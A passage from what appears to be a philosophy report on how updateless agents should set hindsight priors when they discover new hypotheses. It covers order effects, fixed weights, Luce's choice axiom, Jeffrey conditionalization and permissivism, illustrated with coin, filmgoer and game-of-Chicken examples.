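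Weak merger returns in general. Once someone has formulated the true hypothesis, the agent's predictions for the next outcome converge on the true probabilities with probability one, however many false hypotheses follow. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that strong merger also returns, but they have not proved it.

The repair prevents old evidence from supporting a new theory, though Wenmackers and Romeijn had wanted their framework to allow this. In the earlier illustration, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit raised the probability of general relativity from 0.01 to 0.99. Under the repair, it would stay at 0.01 until new observations came in, which seems much too low.

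### Whether an updateless agent can use the repair

Neither Sterkenburg and de Heide nor Macé and colleagues discuss this question, so what follows is analysis and not a published result.

An updateless agent has reason to care about the guarantee. It bets like an updating agent when nothing in other branches depends on the bet, so the made-to-fit hypothesis would lead it to pay up to 87 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Giving the hypothesis a prior of 0.01 also makes the observed sequence about 11 times as probable, which would distort the agent's choices across branches, as counting the tears twice did.

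However, convergence helps an updateless agent less than an ordinary one. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually disregarding branches that didn't happen. The agent that pays Omega every week does so even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

Formally, an updateless agent could adopt the repair. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that the repaired agent's actual predictions match those of its hindsight prior, so there is a single prior by which it could rank policies. But the repair specifies what the new hypothesis predicts only along the sequence that occurred, so it doesn't determine what the hypothesis would have predicted for the fifth toss if the third had come out differently. An updating agent never needs those missing predictions, but an updateless agent may have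 a lot at stake in the branches they cover.

The more serious problem is that this isn't the prior the agent should have had at time 0. Suppose someone suggests after ten tosses that the coin is biased toward heads. The repair puts the weight on the hypothesis that the coin behaved as the agent expected for ten tosses and has been biased since. Nobody at time 0 had a reason to single out the tenth toss, which matters only because that is when someone had the idea.

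This repair would be disastrous for Alice. She planned always to dare, and her old prior gave probability 0 to the predictor daring against that plan. If the crazy type has to match her past predictions, then it too was certain to swerve, and always daring is worth 0 however large p(C) is. So she dares, as she would if she were closed-minded. The repair prevents the new hypothesis from changing her beliefs about anything that has already happened, including the predictor's move.

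One might defend the repair by arguing that what an agent should have believed depends partly on where its beliefs would lead. In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) argues that convergence to the truth is a basic norm for posteriors, from which we can derive constraints on priors. For instance, if all ravens are black, a scientist's prior should make the credence that they are all black approach 1 as the scientist sees more black ravens. An open-minded agent could use such a norm in setting its priors. But each hindsight prior in the coin example, taken by itself, already satisfies the norm for the fair coin. To support the repair, the norm would have to apply to the agent's whole series of priors, and it is hard to see why a requirement on the series should determine what the agent ought to have believed at the start.

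MacKay's answer suits an updateless agent better because the reason for it was just as good before the first toss. Dividing the 0.01 among all 1,024 sequences left the made-to-fit hypothesis with the same posterior as the repair did, 0.01. In this case the repair is a shortcut for counting the rivals that the agent would have taken equally seriously if the data had been different. Where a theory has few such rivals, as general relativity plausibly did, the shortcut penalizes it too heavily, and the agent should count the old evidence in its favor.

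There are also few alternatives to Alice's crazy predictor, since a predictor has only two moves. Suppose she first gives it probability 0.16, then realizes that a driver who always swerves deserved as much consideration, and splits the 0.16 evenly between the two. Always daring is now worth −0.8. Swerving when dared is worth −0.92, because she loses nothing with that policy against a driver who always swerves. So she dares, though she would have swerved with the full 0.16 on the crazy predictor.

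## Whether the order of discovery matters

Alice thought of the crazy predictor before she thought of the driver who always swerves. She could just as easily have thought of them in the opposite order. It would be odd if her hindsight prior depended on the order, since the order changes neither the list of hypotheses nor what she knew at time 0.

An agent that conditionalizes a single prior on ordinary evidence ends up with the same credences whichever piece of evidence it learns first. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) calls this property informational path independence. When it fails, the result is a primacy effect if earlier information counts for more and a recency effect if later information does.

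Hardly anyone has asked whether discoveries have the same property. Neither Steele and Stefánsson's book on limited awareness nor Romanovskiy's thesis has a section on order, and the closest to a direct treatment is Schipper's work on sampling species. The proof and most of the examples below are therefore this report's own analysis rather than published results.

### Adding hypotheses one at a time

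Suppose an agent starts with a single hypothesis, A, and gives every new hypothesis probability 1/3 when it comes up. Each time, the probabilities of the old hypotheses all shrink by the same factor, so the agent always obeys reverse Bayesianism.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1 | – | – |
| **After thinking of B** | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |
| **After thinking of C** | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

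If the agent had thought of C before B, it would have ended with 4/9 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/9 for C. Both histories follow the rule, because A stays twice as likely as B when C comes up in the table, and A stays twice as likely as C when B comes up in the reversed order. Reverse Bayesianism compares an agent's credences before and after a discovery and doesn't constrain what they would have been if the ideas had come in another order.

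This is a recency effect, because each hypothesis loses a third of its credence every time another is added. A catch-all can instead favor earlier hypotheses, as when Alice gave each new one half of what was left in her reserve.

Evidence and discoveries can also come in either order. Seeing the tearful crowd raised the filmgoer's probability for drama from 0.10 to about 0.36. If the filmgoer had thought of drama only after seeing the crowd, and given it 0.10 at that point, it would have stayed at 0.10. A hindsight prior avoids this discrepancy because the 0.10 applies at time 0 in both cases, and the filmgoer then updates on the tears.

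### Splitting hypotheses one at a time

The order of refinements can matter too. Suppose the filmgoer has not thought about the film's language, which could be French, Italian or German. The filmgoer draws one distinction at a time and divides the credence equally at each step.

| First question | Second question | French | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French or not?** | If not, Italian or German? | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
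| **German or not?** | If not, French or Italian? | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both filmgoers end up with the same three possibilities, and both keep their old ratios, since splitting "not French" in two leaves its total at 1/2. But they still disagree about whether French or German is more likely.

The problem arises because the second question comes up under only one answer to the first. Halving causes no problem when each question arises whatever the answer to the other. For example, if the filmgoer wonders whether the film is long or short and whether its language is easy or difficult, each of the four combinations gets 1/4 whichever question comes first.

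### An order effect in Chicken

Suppose Alice gives each new type of predictor a probability of 0.11. One new type is the crazy type, and the other is an imitator, which copies whatever normal predictors do instead of working out what is best for itself. Facing an imitator is no worse for Alice than facing a normal predictor, so the threshold for p(C) is still 1/10.

| Order of discovery | Normal | Imitator | Crazy | Value of always daring | What Alice does when dared |
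|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitator, then crazy** | 0.7921 | 0.0979 | 0.11 | −1.10 | swerves |
| **Crazy, then imitator** | 0.7921 | 0.11 | 0.0979 | −0.979 | dares |

In the second row, Alice would have swerved after her first discovery, but she goes back to daring because she has thought of a driver who poses no special danger. Giving each new type a larger share would only delay the switch. If each got 0.2, she would go back to daring after thinking of four harmless types.

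A normal predictor that could choose what to tell Alice would mention crazy drivers last, because it gains when she swerves. Macé and colleagues tolerate this kind of exploitation because the agent's policy is still best by its new prior. That defense fails here because Alice has the same hypotheses and standards in both rows, so she can't maintain that her prior should have been 0.11 in one and 0.0979 in the other.

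Even if Alice's prior didn't depend on the order of discovery, her behavior might, because her earlier actions limit the policies she can still follow. If she had thought of the crazy type before agreeing to play, she might have stayed at home, but she can't once the cars are moving. This difference arises because she had the idea late, and it doesn't mean that anything is wrong with her prior.

### When the order makes no difference

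Let S be the set of hypotheses an agent is aware of, all incompatible with one another, and let P_S be its prior over them. Suppose that every hypothesis gets some positive probability and that two conditions hold:

- P_S depends only on which hypotheses are in S, and not on the order in which the agent found them.
- Adding hypotheses never changes the ratio between old ones.

Then each hypothesis h has a fixed weight w(h), and its probability is its share of the total weight:

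P_S(h) = w(h) / Σ w(g), where the sum runs over every hypothesis g in S.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick any hypothesis r as a yardstick and set w(r) = 1. For every other hypothesis h, consider the prior of an agent aware of only r and h, and let w(h) be the ratio of h to r in that prior.
2. Take any larger set S that contains r. An agent could reach S by starting with r and h and adding the rest, which would leave the ratio of h to r at w(h). It could also start with r and some other member g, which would leave the ratio of g to r at w(g). By the first condition, both routes lead to the same P_S, so both ratios hold in it at once.
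3. If S doesn't contain r, add it. In the enlarged set, any two hypotheses h and g stand in the ratio w(h) to w(g). Adding r can't have changed that ratio, so they stood in it before.
4. The probabilities in every set are therefore proportional to the weights. Since they must sum to 1, dividing by the total weight gives the formula.

Conversely, any fixed positive weights satisfy both conditions. Only their relative sizes matter, so doubling them all changes nothing.

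If A has weight 2 and B and C have weight 1 each, B gets 1/3 when it joins A, and C then gets 1/4. A ends up with 1/2 and B and C with 1/4 each, even if C comes before B. The agent that always gave newcomers 1/3 in effect gave C three quarters of A's weight when C came last and half of A's weight when C came first.

A parallel result holds for refinements. If the agent's credence in a proposition never depends on what other distinctions it has drawn, or when, then all its credences must come from one probability function. In the example of the two filmgoers, a single function that gave French 1/2 and German 1/2 would have to give Italian 0. So a filmgoer who meets this condition and gives Italian a positive probability can't always split credence equally when a new question comes up.

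The formula for weights is familiar from psychology. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed a "choice axiom" for how people choose from a menu. It implies that the ratio between the chances of picking two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, so each option has a fixed weight. In the version for awareness, the menu is the set of hypotheses the agent has thought of.

A standard objection to Luce's axiom also applies here. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If all three options had equal weight, the commuter would drive only a third of the time, but surely the blue bus would replace some of the red bus trips and none of the car trips. Mahtani's coin has the same structure. Heads corresponds to the car, while the lion and Stonehenge correspond to the two buses. Fixed weights prevent order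 effects, but they give the wrong answer when a new hypothesis is a variety of an old one.

If Alice gives the crazy type and the imitator each 11/89 of the normal type's weight, p(C) is 0.11 before she thinks of the imitator and 11/111, or about 0.099, once she has thought of both. She then dares, regardless of which type she thought of first. But if she decides that imitators were among the drivers she had been calling normal, their credence should come from the normal type alone, so p(C) stays at 0.11 and she swerves.

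### Weights that precede the hypothesis

An agent that meets both conditions behaves as if every hypothesis had a weight before anyone had conceived of it. If there are finitely many hypotheses, these weights are the prior of an agent aware of all of them. Each earlier prior is then this full prior conditionalized on the truth being among the hypotheses found by then. Chakravarty and colleagues note the same relation for a single discovery, but with fixed weights the same full prior works for every discovery.

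The simplicity prior, 2^(−K(H)), is an example of fixed weights. A catch-all can work similarly. Suppose Alice reserves 0.3 and her standards give 0.08 to the crazy type and 0.05 to the imitator. She can take these amounts out of the reserve in either order. This fits de Canson's view that all awareness growth is refinement. It also fits a suggestion in *Unforeseen Evidence* that one event could stand for everything the agent does not yet understand, and that each discovery would take up part of that event. But order matters again if the amount taken depends on how much is left, as it did when Alice gave each newcomer half.

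Alice could calculate a weight for crazy drivers the moment she thought of them and still satisfy both conditions, so the proof does not show that she had an opinion about them beforehand. Mahtani thinks people often have dispositional attitudes toward things they have not considered, and could therefore treat some of the weights as attitudes the agent already had. But for a physicist in 1850, the weight on special relativity is more naturally treated as what the physicist's standards would have implied about the theory.

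Schipper distinguishes two ways economists use reverse Bayesianism. One is as a rule for changing beliefs when an agent becomes aware of something. The other is as a consistency condition between the beliefs that go with different levels of awareness, without supposing that anyone moves from one level to another. Order effects can't arise in the second use, because nobody discovers anything. Hindsight priors seem closer to the second use, since each one specifies what an agent with a given list of hypotheses should have believed at time 0.

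### Revising the last prior or starting again

An agent that discovers a new hypothesis can build its next hindsight prior in two ways. It can revise the last one by giving the new hypothesis a share and scaling down the rest. Or it can set the last one aside and apply its principles for setting priors to the full list of hypotheses, as Macé and colleagues would prefer.

Recomputing from principles removes order effects as long as the principles stay the same. If the filmgoer applies the principle of indifference to French, Italian and German, each gets 1/3 whichever language came to mind first. But a filmgoer who had already given German 1/2 must lower it to 1/3, which changes the ratio of German to the other languages combined from 1:1 to 1:2.

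Whether the change in ratio is a problem depends on where the old ratio came from. The filmgoer's 1:1 came from dividing credence equally between the only two known options, so there is little reason to keep it once there are three. The 1:1 between heads and tails came from the fairness of the coin. An agent that divided its credence equally among heads, lion and Stonehenge would give heads 1/3, which is plainly wrong. A better principle assigns 1/2 to each side of a fair coin, however many engravings are possible. So recomputing the prior works only if the principles used include the agent's reasons for its old credences.

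Revising treats the agent's old credences as a summary of the reasons behind them, which is legitimate for ordinary evidence. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) distinguishes two consequences of Bayes' rule. One is order independence, and the other is "prior sufficiency", which means that an agent's latest beliefs contain everything it needs from past information. Sarnoff points out that research on how people update over time has concentrated on order independence.

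Prior sufficiency fails when awareness grows, because two agents can have the same credences for different reasons, as Mahtani's guest and the agent with the coin do.

Another reason not to give the last hindsight prior much authority is that Alice didn't hold it at time 0. When she thinks of a second new type, her latest prior is her previous attempt to say what she should have believed, made with a shorter list of hypotheses. If she revises that attempt, any mistake in it carries over to the next one. Her original prior at least reflects comparisons she actually made before the game.

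As a compromise, an agent could return to its original prior each time it thinks of something new, and add everything it has discovered so far as a single batch. For example, it might start with A₁ and A₂ at 1/2 each and give the batch 1/3 in total, divided equally among the discoveries.

| | A₁ | A₂ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original prior** | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| **After thinking of B** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
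| **After thinking of B and C, in either order** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The two original hypotheses stay equally likely, and the order of B and C makes no difference. The ratio of A₁ to B changes from 1:1 to 2:1 when the agent discovers C. Since the agent isn't using fixed weights, the proof implies that some ratio had to change. The one that changed was a ratio the agent had reconstructed, not one from the original prior.

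Alice must still choose how much probability to give the new types in total and how to divide it among them. If she gives them 0.11 and divides it equally, the crazy type gets 0.055 once she has thought of the imitator, so she dares. Adding harmless types still lowers the crazy type's probability, though it no longer matters when she thinks of them.

Even if the agent recomputes her prior, the order of discovery can still matter if her principles change along the way. Suppose Alice thinks of crazy drivers first, which leads her to ask how such drivers could have evolved, and she then judges every later type the same way. If she had thought of the imitator first, she might have kept using the principle of indifference. Her hindsight prior would then differ between the two histories, but only because her principles are better in one than in the other, and in the history where they are worse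 she could still improve them.

### Exchangeability in species sampling

The models that statisticians use to predict new species show how an agent can keep discovering things without the order of discovery mattering. They rely on exchangeability, which for draws from a known list means that any rearrangement of a sequence is as likely as the original. For example, heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads.

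An agent that doesn't know what kinds there are can't apply this to sequences of named kinds. Schipper's agent considers only which draws match each other. Suppose a biologist is about to catch three insects, and let "a" stand for the kind of the first insect and "b" for the next new kind. There are three ways to catch two of one kind and one of another: aab, aba and abb. *Partition exchangeability* requires the biologist to consider all three equally likely. De Morgan's rule gives

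aab: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

aba: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

abb: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

The first fraction is the chance that the second insect is the same kind as the first (for aab) or a new kind (for the others). The second fraction is the chance that the third insect then completes the pattern.

The same thing happens once the kinds have names. In one of Schipper's examples, an urn holds red and blue balls and the agent is initially unaware of both colors. If the agent draws red and then blue, De Morgan's rule gives 1/3 each to red, blue and some new color. Drawing blue and then red leads to the same credences, although the agent's beliefs after one draw were different. The order doesn't matter because a color's weight depends on how often it has come up, not on when it first appeared.

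Schipper remarks that after both draws, the agent can also work out what it would have believed if blue had come first. Schipper thinks such counterfactuals may not matter to an agent deciding alone but could matter in games. They would matter to an updateless agent even when it decides alone, because its policy has to cover the branches in which blue came first.

Discovering a new kind can change the ratios between the probabilities of known kinds even when the order of discovery doesn't matter. Schipper shows that partition exchangeable beliefs can violate reverse Bayesianism, though the De Morgan rule and its best-known generalizations satisfy it. Suppose the biologist is unsure how strongly past surprises should raise the expectation of further ones, and gives equal credence to α = 0 and α = 0.5, with θ = 1. After catching one insect of kind a and two of kind b, the biologist thinks the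 next is about 2.27 times as likely to be b as a. If the next insect belongs to a third kind, that ratio rises to about 2.43. It rises because the new kind is evidence for the higher α, which favors common species over rare ones, but the final credences still don't depend on the order of the catches.

But the biologist discovers kinds by catching them, while Alice may think of a type without having encountered an example of it. There is also no obvious reason to treat ideas as draws made under similar conditions, since having one idea often leads to another.

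### Whether order dependence is a fault

Philosophers have argued at length about order effects in a different rule, Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. If an experience changes an agent's credence in E to x, the rule sets its credence in any other proposition H to

P′(H) = P(H | E) × x + P(H | not E) × (1 − x).

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, apply the rule to someone who reads newspaper columns about an election. The reader gives candidate X a 40% chance of winning and candidate Y, who is running for a different seat, a 50% chance. These figures come from giving 30% to both winning, 10% to X alone, 20% to Y alone and 40% to neither. One columnist gives X an 80% chance, and another gives Y a 60% chance.

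If the reader adopts each columnist's figure and then applies Jeffrey's rule, they end up with 78% for X and 60% for Y when they read about X first, but 80% for X and 74% for Y when they read about Y first. The result generally also depends on order if the reader splits the difference with each columnist.

Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend multiplying the odds instead. The reader's odds on X are 2 to 3 and the columnist's are 4 to 1, which gives 8 to 3, or about 73%. They prove that, among methods that satisfy four conditions they consider plausible for many situations, only this one makes the order irrelevant in every case. One condition is that swapping the reader's and columnist's opinions leaves the result unchanged, which makes sense only if the two are equally well informed. The method works because each column multiplies the reader's odds by a fixed factor, and factors can be multiplied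 in any order.

Fixed weights work for discoveries for much the same reason. An agent that gives every new hypothesis a credence of 1/3 is like a reader who adopts each columnist's figure, because both set a credence regardless of what came before. A weight instead sets how the new hypothesis compares with each of the others.

It is easy to make mistakes about when successive updates give the same result in either order. Wagner (2022), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, reports a subtle error on this point in one of Jeffrey's papers. Jeffrey found the correction but never discussed it in print.

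Lange (2000) argued in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* that order effects are not a defect, because reversing the order of the credences is not the same as reversing the order of the experiences behind them. Suppose a filmgoer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a film is a thriller. A glimpse of a dark poster raises this to 0.8, and a friend's hazy recollection that the film was funny brings it back to 0.5. If the friend had spoken first, the credence would have dropped to 0.2 and the poster would have raised it to 0.5, so the final credence is the same in either order. Reversing the credences instead, so that they go to 0.5 and then to 0.8, would require a different pair of experiences.

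The agent that ended with 4/9, 2/9 and 1/3 could defend itself in the same way. Perhaps it gave C 1/3 because it judged C to be three quarters as plausible as A. If it had thought of C before B, the same judgment would have led it to give C 3/7. B would then have received 2/9 on arrival, and the final credences would have been the same. On this account, an agent that gave 1/3 first to C and then to B, each on arrival, would be expressing different judgments about B and C.

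This defense works for an agent whose shares come from such judgments, but it doesn't help Alice if her policy is to give every newcomer 0.11, because she would then use the same numbers in either order.

Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's reply fails as a general defense of Jeffrey's framework. If the reply is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule differ from the evidence an agent conditionalizes on in a way that Cassell thinks makes them defective. On this argument, the framework is flawed either because the order of its inputs matters or because it has the wrong kind of inputs. A similar complaint applies to revising a prior by shares. If the share a newcomer should get depends on what else the agent has already thought of, a procedure that starts from the share leaves out the judgment that determines it.

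Sometimes the order should matter. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine interviewing two pundits. One of them will give a serious opinion if asked first, but if asked second will be so insulted that they adopt wild views. The order in which ideas occur to someone could also be informative. If Alice thought of the crazy driver only after fifty other types, she might take this as a sign that such drivers are rare, assuming that common things come to mind first.

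An agent that updates can use that sign like any other evidence. It is of more limited use in constructing a hindsight prior, because Alice had these ideas after time 0. The delay may help her recall how unusual crazy drivers would have seemed to her before the game, much as surprise helped Mahtani's guest. This helps her estimate a weight, but she should arrive at the same weight if she learns the same thing in some other way.

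Alice can test the probability she gives the crazy type by imagining that the two ideas had come to her in the opposite order. If she would have given it 0.11 in one case and 0.0979 in the other, with no reason for the difference, then her standards allowed both numbers and her choice depended on the order. That would be a mistake if only one prior was reasonable at time 0, but if several were, both numbers might have been acceptable.

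## Whether more than one prior is rational

Permissivists hold that the same evidence can allow more than one rational set of credences. Their opponents accept the Uniqueness Thesis, that the evidence allows only one. If uniqueness is true, at most one of Alice's two figures for the crazy predictor, 0.11 and 0.0979, was rational, and she has to work out which. If permissivism is true, both may have been rational, even though she would swerve on one and dare on the other.

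In *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew remarks that awareness growth is only really a problem for permissivists. Someone who accepts uniqueness can ignore what the agent used to believe and ask which credences its evidence now supports. Some views say credences should match an objective degree of support that the evidence gives each proposition, while others say they should be as noncommittal as the evidence permits. Either kind of view would yield a hindsight prior directly if applied to what the agent knew at time 0. A permissivist has to ask how far the agent's old credences constrain its new ones.

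### Six arguments for conditionalization

Pettigrew takes six arguments that agents should conditionalize on new evidence and asks what each implies when awareness grows instead. The arguments come in pairs, one about practical payoffs and one about accuracy, meaning how close credences are to the truth.

Brown argued in 1976 that an agent's prior favors the plan to conditionalize over other plans for updating, whatever decision the agent later faces. Greaves and Wallace made the corresponding argument about accuracy in 2006. One obstacle to extending these arguments is that nobody can plan how to respond to the idea of a second tenant without already having that idea. Pettigrew thinks we can get around this by treating plans as dispositions, or as a way to judge the agent from outside. A more serious obstacle is that the agent can't calculate a plan's expected value, because it would have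 to know which credences the plan would give it in each possible world. The worlds it can distinguish determine what evidence it will get, but not what ideas it will have. The arguments therefore yield only the norm Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

One could do the calculation for the agent, using a larger prior that agrees with the old one on every proposition to which the old one assigned a credence. This yields Conservatism, the norm that an agent should keep all its old credences. Pettigrew objects that this approach begs the question, because it assumes that only priors that agree with the old one are suitable for the calculation.

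David Lewis argued that unless an agent's prior is a weighted average of the credences it might end up with, someone can offer it bets now and later that together lose it money in every possible world. Briggs and Pettigrew proved a similar result for accuracy. This averaging requirement, which Pettigrew calls the Weak Reflection Principle, applies to awareness growth but rules out very little. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. They plan to raise "right" to 7/12 if they think of the distinction between socialists and communists, and to raise "left" to 7/12 if they think of the one between social and fiscal conservatives. Neither change makes sense, but the two possible credences in "right", 7/12 and 5/12, average to 1/2, so the plan satisfies the principle. And if we judge only the change the agent actually made, we can always make it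 satisfy the principle by inventing a balancing response to some idea the agent never had.

Gallow's accuracy argument, which doesn't rely on plans, is that an agent that gets new evidence stops caring about accuracy in the worlds the evidence rules out. It should then adopt the credences with the highest expected accuracy in the remaining worlds, calculated from its old prior, which means conditionalizing. A refinement rules out no worlds, so the old credences still have the highest expected accuracy, and the agent should keep them. After an expansion, the old worlds no longer cover every possibility, so expected accuracy can't be calculated.

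| Arguments | Norm for awareness growth | Pettigrew's view |
|---|---|---|
| **Brown; Greaves and Wallace** | Anything Goes | no constraint |
| **Lewis; Briggs and Pettigrew** | Weak Reflection Principle | too weak |
| **Gallow and its practical version, refinement** | Conservatism | too strong |
| **Gallow and its practical version, expansion** | nothing stronger than Anything Goes | no constraint |

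To show that Conservatism is too strong, Pettigrew imagines someone who gives credence 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist and conservative, and then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. It seems reasonable for them to move to 1/4 each, since they would have chosen those credences had they known of all four options from the start. A hindsight prior is based on the same reasoning. The argument also relies on the principle of indifference, which made crazy drivers more probable when Alice counted their cars by color. But Pettigrew only needs 1/4 each to be permissible, not required.

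### When a prior loses its authority

The arguments for Conservatism assume that the agent still accepts its old prior as a standard for evaluating new credences. Pettigrew argues that, for a permissivist, the prior's authority can't come from being more rational than the alternatives. It comes only from the agent seeing the world through that prior, which the agent can stop doing. Illness, grief or a new idea can make people step back from their beliefs.

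Becoming aware of a new possibility usually unsettles only some of an agent's credences. Someone who thinks of leftists for the first time may reconsider Jan's politics but not the number of white rhinos left in the wild. Pettigrew suggests that, roughly, old credences lose their authority when the agent realizes it would have set priors that lead to different credences had it been more aware at the outset. This describes what tends to happen, but Pettigrew thinks no norm governs when a prior should lose its authority. He concludes that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than responses to evidence.

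An expansion gives an agent some reason to revise its old credences. An agent that gives credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative will pay £1 for a bet on each that returns £3 if it wins. With all three bets, the agent breaks even if Jan is any of these and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist, so it can lose money but never gain any.

Alice is in the same position when she gives probability 1 to the normal predictor. The bets give her a reason to raise p(C) above 0, but none of the six arguments favors 0.05 over 0.15.

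### The case for subjectivism

On subjectivism, the most permissive view, any coherent credences are rational if the agent is certain of its evidence and of what it can know by reason alone. The usual objection is that someone who knows nothing about a coin but is 99% confident of heads seems irrational. De Canson replies in *Why Subjectivism?* that this objection assumes credences are rational when they serve some aim, such as accuracy or success in action. One might instead think they are rational when the agent's means of finding things out warrant them.

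De Canson's argument for subjectivism starts from this second idea. People have two means of inquiry, reason and observation. An agent who used both perfectly would know everything knowable a priori and everything she had observed, but she would still not know how an untossed coin will land. De Canson concludes that, even for her, no credence about the unobserved has more warrant than any other.

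One objection is that reason and observation together can do what neither can do alone. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that reason reveals how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. The philosopher Frank Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relations of support, and suspected that other people could not either, since they agreed so little about them. At the 2020 joint session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society, a commenter suggested to de Canson that reflecting on one's evidence might be a means of inquiry, and might warrant a credence of 0.5 that a wrapped book contains poems. This seems to be Keynes's proposal again, and Ramsey's reply applies to it too.

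Knowing the objective chances would help, but de Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, argues that reason and observation can't reveal those either, unless "chance" just means a summary of what has already happened. Alice could learn from accident records how often past drivers refused to swerve, but not that the next driver will be like them.

If this view is right, nobody has more reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow than to expect that it won't, which de Canson acknowledges is skepticism about induction. Alice could rationally assign not only 0.05 or 0.15, but also one in a million or 0.99.

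De Canson is willing to grant that subjectivism fails if credences are supposed to serve an aim, and an updateless agent's prior has one, which is to rank policies. Alice could therefore accept that her evidence warrants no particular p(C) and still have grounds for thinking that 0.99 would serve her badly. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, also argues against Howson that we can't justify conditionalization as a rule of inference without also justifying the priors. So Alice can't defend an arbitrary prior by saying that learning from it isn't arbitrary. That defence wouldn't help her anyway, because she ranks her policies by the prior itself.

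### The case for a single prior

Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition. Irrational Ira is certain from the outset that the moon is made of green cheese, and each green emerald he sees makes him less confident that the next one will be green. Ira is coherent, so subjectivists have to call him rational.

Beddor finds the usual remedies either too weak or too strong. Forbidding certainty about contingent matters would still let Ira be 99% sure about the cheese. The principle of indifference would make him give as much credence to worlds where induction fails as to worlds where it works, so observing some emeralds would never teach him anything about the rest.

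Beddor's own remedy comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. By analogy, a prior is justified only if it tends to be *accurate* across such situations. If a proposition is true in a share f of the relevantly similar worlds, and we measure inaccuracy by squared error, the reliability of a credence c is

R(c) = 1 − [f(1 − c)² + (1 − f)c²].

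This is highest when c equals f. Suppose that the predictor is crazy in 8% of the worlds relevantly similar to Alice's.

| p(C) | Reliability | What Alice does when dared |
|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.9255 | dares |
| **0.08** | 0.9264 | dares |
| **0.15** | 0.9215 | swerves |
| **0.99** | 0.0983 | swerves |

The measure easily rules out 0.99, but it barely distinguishes the other three. Since Beddor requires only "sufficient" reliability, a bar of 0.92 would permit both 0.05 and 0.15. Beddor tentatively suggests setting the bar at the highest score the agent can reach. If Alice could reach 0.9264, only 0.08 would meet the bar, and the view would come close to uniqueness.

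Alice would still have to know which worlds count in judging a prior's reliability, and Beddor leaves open whether they are those most like the actual world or those where conditions are normal. The choice matters a great deal to an updateless agent. If the driver in front of her has refused to swerve all its life, it is crazy in every world similar to the actual one, and the most reliable prior for "crazy" is 1. She would then swerve, just as if she had updated on the driver's type. Averaging over normal conditions might avoid this, but she would need to know how common crazy drivers are in those conditions, which is roughly what she was trying to find out.

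Wallmann and Williamson (2020) give another argument for objective constraints in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*. They argue that subjective Bayesianism conflicts with ordinary standards of what is reasonable when chances inform credences, and that one version of objective Bayesianism avoids the conflict. Even if they are right, their argument may not constrain Alice's prior, because she doesn't know the chance of meeting a crazy driver.

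So there are good grounds for rejecting priors like Ira's, but no available principle picks out one number between 0.05 and 0.15. There may be a uniquely rational number, but nobody knows how to find it, so in practice Alice has much the same freedom as she would under a moderate permissivism.

### Two agents with the same history

Suppose two Alices have had the same experiences and thought of the same hypotheses, but one gives the crazy type a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.15.

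| | p(C) = 0.05 | p(C) = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of always daring** | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Value of swerving when dared** | −1 | −1 |
| **An updateless agent, when dared** | dares | swerves |
| **An agent that updates, when dared** | swerves | swerves |

Each updateless Alice thinks the other's policy is worse than her own by 0.5. One of them crashes whenever the predictor is crazy, but if both priors are rational, neither is making a mistake.

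The usual defense of a free choice of priors is that evidence will eventually correct them. This works for the agents that update, which both swerve as soon as the predictor dares, but not for the updateless pair. The Alice who gave 0.05 still dares, though she can be certain that the driver is crazy. Omega's weekly visits are a more extreme case. Two updateless agents whose priors for tails were 0.5 and 0.995 both know that the coin landed tails, but the first pays every week and the second never does.

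Some evidence can still lead the two Alices to the same action, because an updateless policy can respond to what the agent sees. Suppose that 40% of crazy drivers have a dented bumper, compared with 10% of normal ones, and that Alice can see the bumper before anyone moves. Her plan for dented cars doesn't affect how normal drivers of undented cars treat her, so she can weigh the two cases separately. Among dented cars, the probability of a crazy driver is 0.17 under one prior and 0.41 under the other, so both Alices swerve when the driver of a dented car dares. They still disagree when the evidence is the predictor's own move, because a normal predictor's move depends on Alice's policy.

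### Choosing a convenient weight

If every value of p(C) from 0.05 to 0.15 is rational, then when Alice sees the predictor dare, she can decide that p(C) should have been 0.15 and swerve. She then does what an agent that updates would do, while claiming to follow her prior.

The predictor can foresee this. Alice would like it to believe that she gives the crazy type 0.05, so that it swerves, and she would like to use 0.15 if it dares anyway. But a normal predictor that knows her this well will dare every time, and she gets −1. By the lights of 0.05, which she accepts as a rational prior, she has thrown away 0.5. (By the lights of 0.15 she has lost nothing, so the objection has less force for an agent that would have settled on 0.15 anyway.)

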